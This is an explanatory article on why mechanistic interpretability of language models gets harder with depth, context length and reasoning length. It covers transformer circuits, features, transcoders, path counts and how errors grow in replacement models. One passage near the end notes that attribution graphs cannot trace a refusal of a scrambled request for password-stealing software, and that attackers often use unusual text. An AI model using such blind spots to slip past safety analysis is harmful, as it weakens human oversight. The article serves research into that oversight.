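# Why mechanistic interpretability of large language models gets harder with depth, context length and reasoning length

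## What it means to understand a language model circuit by circuit

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. It now mainly studies large language models, which are networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, and nobody records what any of them is for. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and it begins with models of at most two layers. The large models of late 2026 have dozens of layers, accept about a million tokens of text and can write tens of thousands of tokens on a single task. An explanation has more to cover as each of these numbers grows.

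### One prompt through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer or a close relative of one. The design is easiest to follow through a single example. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly continues with "Austin".

The prompt has ten tokens, counting each word and the colon as one. The embedding matrix $W_E$, a table of learned numbers, maps each token to a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The model therefore has ten parallel streams. Every layer reads from the streams and adds its output back, so a stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers below have added. The stream does no computation itself, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel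 between layers. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer works in two stages. In the first, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out some scaling and normalisation, a head computes

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

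Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and the shares for each $i$ add up to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which form the head's QK circuit, determine those shares. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which form its OV circuit, turn the content of position $j$ into the vector $h_i$ that the head adds at position $i$. Because separate circuits determine where a head attends and what it copies, an explanation of the head has to cover both. At the last token, "is", one head's QK circuit might direct attention to place names, and therefore to "Dallas", and its OV circuit might then copy to "is" the information about the city that earlier layers have stored at "Dallas".

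In the second stage, an MLP layer processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a vector scaled by the result back to the stream. MLP layers have been harder to analyze than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The whole computation, from input tokens to probabilities, is one forward pass.

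A correct answer does not show whether Claude works out the state first, because a model with a single attention layer could give the same answer without doing so. A model with no layers reduces to the product $W_U W_E$. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at "is" it has no access to Dallas. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model without MLP layers amounts to a table of current-token and next-token pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and B is the current token, make C more likely". With the rule "Dallas … is → Austin", such a model would complete the prompt correctly without representing Texas.

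### Features and how researchers extract them

Understanding a model circuit by circuit requires parts that researchers can name. Neurons are mostly poor candidates because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), reports the same problem with attention heads. Most current work therefore looks for features, which are directions or units inside the model that represent something a person can name, such as Texas or an upcoming rhyme. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), defines features more strictly, as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler ones. The two definitions may not pick out the same things, and there is no agreed test for whether a feature is the right one.

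The usual explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a plane has only two dimensions, but it can represent three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a neuron that cuts off negative values will discard. If two features are active at that strength, each reads as only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when features are rarely active together.

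The residual stream's limited size creates pressure for something like superposition. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them must pass information through it to just as many neurons above. Researchers dispute how far real models rely on superposition, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

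If features do overlap, something has to pull them apart, and the most common tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. A common version minimises

$$\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 ,$$

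where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. A researcher then reads through the passages of text on which a given feature is strongest and gives it a label. If the passages all concern Texas, it becomes a "Texas" feature.

A transcoder has almost the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons and show what the layer does, while a sparse autoencoder shows only what is present at one point in the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to all later layers as well as its own.

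Both tools lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features the tools find also depend on their training data, which is a problem for a method meant to recover the model's own basic units. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

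### The Dallas circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles the Dallas prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on the model and replaced the model's MLP neurons with these features. They then drew an attribution graph, which maps how the active features influenced one another on this one prompt and includes extra nodes for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Finally, they removed the weaker nodes and connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

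A short chain remained. Features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas". Features for "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut in which "Dallas" promotes "Austin" without going through "Texas", so Claude uses both the two-step route and the shortcut.

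These results describe the copy of the model that contains transcoder features. To test whether the original model works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues used interventions, which change an internal activation to see what it causes. Ablation removes an activation, and patching replaces it with one from another run. They first set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

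In a more striking test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because "Dallas" was still in the prompt, a model that relied on the shortcut alone should still have answered "Austin". The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some of those needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

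This is good evidence for the Texas step, especially because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. Some agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence, because their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects below that layer appear by construction. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento" here. This example is one of their successes, though. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

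### What a full explanation would have to deliver

How far the Dallas circuit is from a complete explanation, even of this one behaviour, depends on what counts as an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that traces a behaviour to particular variables inside the model and the causal routes between them, shows how these combine, holds for new examples and can be tested by intervention. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

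Together, these definitions set four requirements for an explanation. It has to name the parts and, ideally, state what activates each one and what each one affects. It has to describe how the parts interact. It has to predict what will happen when someone intervenes on them. And it has to cover inputs other than the one used to find it.

The Dallas circuit meets some of these demands better than others. Its main parts are labeled, but some of the computation happens in nodes that nobody can interpret. It describes how features affect one another but takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it contains OV circuits and no QK circuits. It can therefore show that information about Texas reached the last token, but not why the heads attended to the place where that information was. It predicts the effects of several interventions well. It covers only one sentence about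 a handful of places, and it is unknown whether the same features would play the same role in a long legal document that happened to mention Dallas.

The demand about interventions rests on a further condition, that an explanation match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. Two procedures can give identical answers by different steps. People add numbers by carrying digits, but a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. An explanation that said the model carried digits would predict every output correctly but misdescribe every step. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on internal steps explanatory faithfulness, which others call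 mechanistic faithfulness. Only an explanation with explanatory faithfulness gives much reason for trust on inputs that nobody has checked, since an explanation with the wrong steps may match the model's outputs on familiar inputs but not on others.

A partial explanation counts as understanding under the "practical goal" clause in Sharkey and colleagues' definition if it is enough to, say, remove an unwanted behaviour. But anyone who wants assurance about what a model will do in new situations needs something close to the full list.

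### The three lengths

A model's layers run in a fixed order. Layer 40 can use anything layers 1 to 39 have added to the residual stream, but nothing from later layers. In the Dallas prompt, the Texas features have to be active before the features that depend on them, so this chain of inference takes up some of the model's depth, and a longer chain would take up more.

Each token added to the input context brings another residual stream, and attention can move information from it to any later position. The number of layers stays the same, but a given piece of information could have come from more positions.

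A language model generates text in a loop. It picks a token from the output probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass takes the extended text as its input. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom layer if it fits into a token. If Claude had first written "Dallas is in Texas", the intermediate step would have been in the text for later passes to use. Reasoning text written before an answer is called a chain of thought.

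Model depth has hardly changed in years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists 93 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 78 for Tencent's Hy4, both from November 2026. GLM-5.4, from the same month, also has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token passes through 106. Makers of closed models tend to disclose less; Anthropic's *Models overview* lists token limits but no layer counts.

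Some of these designs also differ from the plain transformer that most interpretability work is based on. Hy4 has four residual streams per position. Kimi K3 and its successor use what Moonshot calls attention residuals. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes these as layers reading earlier layers' streams through an attention score. In the Kimi models, the residual stream is no longer a simple running sum, so an explanation has to include which earlier layers a given layer drew on. The MLP layers have changed too. According to *Kimi K3*, the model's official summary, the model has 896 "experts" (alternative blocks of neurons) and selects 16 for each token, so two tokens in the same sentence may pass through different neurons.

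Context has grown much faster than depth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 200,000 tokens, while all four of the company's latest models accept a million, as do most of the large open models in Raschka's catalogue. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, estimates in its profile of OpenAI's model, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, that a million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages. Many models avoid full attention over all that text. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that takes less compute and carries a summary of fixed size from token to token. The other 24 select up to 2,048 tokens at a time.

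The output limit has also risen, from 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 to 128,000 for Anthropic's latest models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 27,000 output tokens per task for GPT-6 Astra and 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, each at its highest effort setting. These averages cover a whole set of benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, June 2026), and some tasks involve dozens of separate turns, so the figures do not describe one unbroken chain of thought. Still, at one forward pass per token, Fable 5.1 runs 78,000 passes on an average task, while the Dallas circuit is a partial account of a single pass.

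## How possible paths multiply with the number of layers

The Dallas circuit follows one short path through the model, but a forward pass contains many other possible paths. Because all layers share the residual stream, information can go through any layer or bypass it, and within a layer it can go through any attention head. Elhage and colleagues write out these paths one by one with a technique they call path expansion. The technique is exact only for models without MLP layers, and for those it gives a definite count of the paths.

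### Expanding a model into paths

We can run a model with one attention layer, no MLP layer and no normalisation on a prompt, then fix each head's attention pattern at its values from that run. Each head is then a linear map, so doubling its input doubles its output. We write $P_h$ for the map of head $h$.

The layer keeps the existing stream and adds the output of every head, so as a whole it applies $I + \sum_h P_h$, where $I$ is the identity, the map that changes nothing. The model embeds the tokens, applies the layer and unembeds the result. Multiplying out the bracket gives

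$$W_U\Big(I + \sum_h P_h\Big)W_E \;=\; W_U W_E + \sum_h W_U P_h W_E .$$

On the left the model is a sequence of stages, and on the right it is a sum of paths from input to output. One path bypasses every head, and each of the others goes through a single head.

A second layer contributes a second bracket. With $g$ standing for heads in layer 2 and $h$ for heads in layer 1, the product expands to

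$$W_U W_E + \sum_h W_U P_h W_E + \sum_g W_U P_g W_E + \sum_g \sum_h W_U P_g P_h W_E .$$

Each term in the new double sum moves information through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 2. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices. If one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, the pair can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

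With 12 heads in each layer, the two-layer expansion has $1 + 24 + 144 = 169 = 13^2$ terms. At every layer a path either bypasses the heads or goes through one of them, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^L$ terms. That is about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ terms for 12 layers of 12 heads, and about $5 \times 10^{190}$ for 96 layers of 96 heads, as in GPT-3.

Nearly all of the terms are long paths. In the model with 12 layers, 144 terms go through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three, while about three quarters of all terms go through 11 or 12. Even a single term is a lot to read, because with the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues use, the OV circuit of one path, written out from input tokens to output tokens, is a table of 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, since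 they know exactly how it works but nobody could hold its contents in mind.

The expansion takes the attention shares as given, but they also depend on paths through earlier layers. A head's attention score for two positions depends on the streams at both. In layer 12 of the same model, each of those streams is a sum of $13^{11}$ terms, and the score contains every pairing of a term from one with a term from the other, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ terms. The attention of one late head can therefore depend on more terms than the model's whole output does when attention is fixed.

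### Induction heads

Heads can combine in three ways. In V-composition, a later head copies what an earlier head wrote, and the two together act as a virtual head. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output affects where the later head attends. Q-composition does this by changing the query at the attending position, and K-composition by changing the keys at the positions it might attend to. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered a two-layer attention-only model and found that it used composition mainly to build what they call induction heads.

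An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, a two-layer model can use one to predict "Sally" after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there, so the residual stream at "Sally" now includes the fact that the preceding token was "Aunt". In layer 2, the induction head at the final "Aunt" attends to positions whose preceding token was also "Aunt", which here is the position of "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies "Sally" and raises that token's score. A one-layer model cannot do this because its heads can match only against the original tokens. It can copy "Sally" as a name that often follows "Aunt", but not because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in this prompt.

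The explanation held up when Elhage and colleagues tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics were useless there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights are also consistent with the explanation, since in every induction head the QK circuit favours matching tokens and the OV circuit favours copying.

Induction heads also show why studying each head separately is not enough. The previous-token head does the same thing at every position, and its behaviour alone does not show that it helps to complete names. Its role depends on which later heads read its output, and every added layer brings more heads that could read it. These connections are easy to miss even in a two-layer model. A software bug in the original analysis hid some of them, and the corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also rely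 on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Why MLP layers stop the expansion

Path expansion works because applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Neurons do not have this property. If a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two paths each supply 0.6, either path alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.2. That 0.2 can't be attributed to either path alone, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention. These neurons are in the MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the problem affects most of the model.

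In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to extend path expansion to nonlinear blocks. If all $L$ blocks in a residual network were linear, the network would split exactly into $2^L$ paths, since each path either enters or skips each block. For nonlinear blocks, they use truncated Taylor series to divide each block's output among its inputs. This gives $2^L$ path terms plus a remainder, which does not generally disappear as they add more terms to the series. In their experiments the remainder could be small, with the summed paths giving output scores close to the model's own. The split also depends on weights that the analyst chooses, so one model has many valid expansions, and what a given path contributes depends partly on that choice once MLP layers are involved.

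Normalisation causes a milder problem. Real models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream. Elhage and colleagues include this factor in the path weights, but paths through different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare.

Researchers can also count the links between parts of the model instead of the routes through it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small transformer with two attention blocks and two MLP blocks. Each block and the final unembedding can read from the embedding and every earlier block, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 links. The number of links grows only with the square of the number of blocks. A model with 96 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block, has 18,721 links but $2^{192}$, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$, routes. The small transformer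 relied on a sparse subset of its links for each algorithm it learned. A list of links is much easier to work with than a list of routes, but it contains less information because what travels along a link depends on everything that arrived at its start.

### Paths between two features

Transcoders partly restore the linearity that MLP layers destroy. If transcoder features replace the neurons and attention is fixed, the direct paths from one feature to another are linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Dallas graph, defines the edge between two features as the sum over all paths that connect them through attention heads and along the residual stream.

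Within each edge between two transcoder features, the number of attention-head paths still grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. At 12 heads per layer, ten layers allow about 138 billion paths. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

This matters when the explanation depends on which heads carried the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the "Aunt" prompt above correctly, and its original attribution graph contained a strong edge from the "Sally" token to the output "Sally". The edge is accurate but gives almost no information about why the model copied that token and not another. To find out, Kamath and colleagues had to identify the heads behind the edge and then examine their QK circuits, but they had no practical way to divide the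 edge among billions of possible chains of heads.

Their solution, which they call checkpointing, is to make every edge cross at most one attention layer, so that no edge can contain a chain of heads. They experimented with three versions:

- A multi-token transcoder replaces an attention layer in much the same way as an ordinary transcoder replaces an MLP layer. A combination of heads carries each of its features from one position to another, with no sequence of heads involved.
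- A sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer adds features as extra nodes, alongside the transcoder features. Whatever leaves an attention layer then has to pass through a node before it reaches the next one.
- A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer supplies all the nodes, and edges connect only features in adjacent layers.

Kamath and colleagues chose the residual-stream version because the other two let errors build up in the stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the graphs. It gives a simple formula for each head's share of an edge. Let a source feature at position $p_s$ have strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature at position $p_t$ have strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$. If $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from the target position to the source position, the head contributes

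$$a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{p_t p_s}\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s .$$

In exchange, they gave up the linearity that transcoders had provided. Each step from one layer to the next still includes an MLP layer, whose neurons this version does not replace. Kamath and colleagues therefore use gradients, which measure how strongly the target would respond to a very small change in the source. For the neuron that outputs the excess over 1, the gradient is 1 when the input is 1.2 and zero when it is 0.9. An edge computed at 1.2 would predict the effect of a small change correctly but that of a large one badly. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

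Checkpointing also leaves the number of routes exponential in the number of layers. An influence that spans ten layers becomes a chain of ten edges with nine intermediate features, and if 100 features are active in each layer, there are $10^{18}$ such chains. Checkpointing does make each edge simple enough to examine, with a labelled feature at both ends and a short list of heads that carry it.

### Computing the total and explaining it

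The sum of all paths can be computed without going through them one at a time. The product $(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)$ expands to eight terms, but two multiplications are enough to compute it. Similarly, a forward pass through the attention-only model with 12 layers adds up all $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ paths in 12 steps.

Attribution graphs exploit this. For each target feature, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass, which works from the target towards the input and yields the edges from all earlier features together. The cost of a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, however many paths each edge contains. They have a similar shortcut for influence that passes through other features. Let $A$ now be the matrix of edge strengths, with signs removed and the inputs to each node scaled to add up to one. Then $A^2$ covers all two-step chains and $A^3$ all three-step chains,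 and the total over every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

which takes a single matrix inversion.

Researchers can compute the combined effect of the paths even though there are exponentially many of them. But an explanation also needs the individual contributions, which the sum does not show. For example, two strong paths with opposite signs can nearly cancel, leaving an edge close to zero that looks the same on the graph as no connection.

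The shortcut does help with one part of explanation, deciding what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues use $B$ to rank nodes by their influence on the output. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. Even so, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which a person then has to interpret.

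### Which paths carry the weight

The number of paths is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be if a few short paths account for most of the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues tested whether they do in their two-layer model. They fixed the attention patterns and first ran the model without adding any head outputs to the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. In the next run they added the heads' outputs from the previous run, which admits paths through one head, and a further run admits paths through two. The improvement from each run to the next shows how much paths of that length contribute. The method needs roughly as many runs as the model has layers, so the computation does not grow exponentially with depth.

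Paths through two heads added little, but the test covers only V-composition, so an induction head counts as a single-head path even though where it attends depends on another head. Elhage and colleagues also thought that virtual heads might well matter more in larger models.

The classic evidence for much deeper networks comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied a network with 54 residual modules. A path can go through or skip each module, so there are $2^{54}$ paths, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 modules. To measure how much each path length matters in training, they sampled paths and recorded the gradient that reached the input along each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. They then multiplied the gradient at each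 length by the number of paths of that length, and found that nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of the total.

They then trained a new network in which each batch of images passed through only 23 randomly chosen modules, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Long paths were evidently unnecessary for training. But 0.45% of $2^{54}$ is still about 80 trillion paths, so there are many paths to consider even if the typical one is shorter. Gradients also show which paths drive learning, and these may differ from the paths that produce a particular output.

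Recent work on language models mainly studies how layers affect one another. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. Few pairs of layers showed strong direct effects, and those pairs were not always close together. In a second test, they skipped a whole layer and let the change carry through all the later layers. Layers in the second half of the model depended little on one another, although each still mattered for the prediction. This suggests that late layers mostly contribute directly to the output, along short paths, while earlier layers build more on each other's results.

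Loss measurements fit that picture. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They attribute this to middle layers that make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out. Such layers would not need long chains. However, this evidence is indirect and averaged over all tokens. A long chain that matters for one token in ten thousand would hardly affect the average, but it could be what a safety researcher wants to find. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect across tokens and prompts instead of the mean because a model might use some of its later layers only rarely, when a problem requires a deep computation.

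The distribution can also change with the architecture. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares 780 links between layers in two versions of a model, one with a new four-branch residual design. In the new version, links between adjacent layers and links spanning more than 12 layers gained weight, while links of intermediate length lost weight. The share of the link from the first layer to layer 15 rose from 0.020 to 0.138. Findings about path length in plain transformers may therefore need rechecking in newer models.

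On individual prompts, Kamath and colleagues often found that a small set of heads carried the edges they were studying. In the "Aunt Sally" case, they picked roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they removed features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from what those heads could match at the "Sally" token, the model stopped recalling Sally and suggested generic aunts' names. The important heads can differ between prompts. Haiku used one set of heads to carry information from "banana" to the colour word when asked whether a banana is yellow, and a different set when asked whether it is red.

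## How errors in an interpretable copy grow from layer to layer

The paths in an attribution graph run through a copy of the model built from transcoder features. The copy is inexact, and each of its layers works on the output of the layers below, so an early error can affect every layer above it. Ameisen and colleagues measured how such errors spread while developing circuit tracing, the method used to make the Dallas graph. They worked mainly on a small 18-layer research model, and also on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

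### Training the copy

Circuit tracing begins with a cross-layer transcoder. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ for what that MLP outputs. The transcoder computes the strengths of the features in that layer as

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right),$$

where JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the MLP's output from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

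$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers together, plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

In the penalty, $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is a single long vector that joins all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors end to end.

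A per-layer transcoder, which rebuilds each MLP from that layer's features alone, needs one decoder matrix per layer, or $L$ in total. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of layer 1 need $L$ decoders, those of layer 2 need $L-1$, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoder covers 17 layers and has 153 decoders instead of 17. A model with 96 MLP layers would need 4,656 instead of 96.

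The extra decoders take computing power to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a transcoder with 2 million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9B version. They still found that cross-layer transcoders were at least as good as per-layer ones trained with the same computing power, because the cross-layer ones needed far fewer features to reach a given quality.

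The largest transcoder trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku has about 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Running the copy on its own

To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues overwrite the output of every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction and let the attention heads work as usual. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the copy and the original rank the same next token first on 50% of prompts. The transcoder's error averages about a ninth in each layer, which is enough to change the top-ranked token on the other half. These prompts are harder than ordinary text, because the test kept only those on which the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%. The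 copy would probably agree with the original more often on text with many easy tokens.

One reason is that the transcoder learns only from the original model's activations. When the copy runs on its own, its second layer receives a stream that already contains the first layer's error. Write $x_\ell$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$ in the original and $\hat x_\ell$ for the stream in the copy. Let $F_\ell$ be everything the layer adds in the original, and $\hat F_\ell$ what it adds in the copy. The error $e_\ell = \hat x_\ell - x_\ell$ then develops as

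$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \big[F_\ell(\hat x_\ell) - F_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \big[\hat F_\ell(\hat x_\ell) - F_\ell(\hat x_\ell)\big].$$

The residual stream carries the old error $e_\ell$ forward. The first bracket is the change that error causes in the layer's output. The second is new error from the transcoder, which may be larger than in training because $\hat x_\ell$ is unlike the streams the transcoder was trained on. In a cross-layer transcoder, $\hat F_\ell$ also uses features from earlier layers, so an early error can enter a later layer directly.

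How fast the total error grows depends heavily on whether each layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. As an illustration, suppose each layer adds at most one unit of new error. If layers pass existing error on unchanged, the total after 17 layers is at most 17 units, and closer to 4 if the new errors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. If each layer also enlarges the existing error by 5%, the limit rises to about 26 units after 17 layers and about 2,100 after 96. Layers can also shrink an error, and later components sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, so the error in a real model may stay far below these limits.

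The error that a copy adds at each layer does not have to increase with depth. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), a transcoder for a 12-layer image classifier reproduced at least 96% of the variation in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Errors can also build up across passes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, warns that small errors in each block can compound over 16 layers and then over four denoising steps, each of which starts from the previous step's result. A language model similarly reuses its own output when it writes a long answer.

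A copy that runs without corrections is still rough. The November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports a match of about 50%.

### Adding the errors back as nodes

A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original answered as it did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs. In the copy, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values and, at every layer and token position, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and its reconstruction. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

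The attribution graph describes this corrected copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely output tokens and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} .$$

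Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, and the sum runs over the layers that feature writes to before the target reads the stream. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ adds up all the paths between the two positions. Because the edges are linear, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

As a made-up example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and each unit of it contributes 0.3 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 0.6. If an error node contributes another 0.2, the total input to "Texas" is 0.8, a quarter of which is unexplained.

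Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an influence cannot be traced back past them. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The graph contains refusal features, but it cannot show what in the request activated them. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a drawback for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text.

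Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, at 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37.

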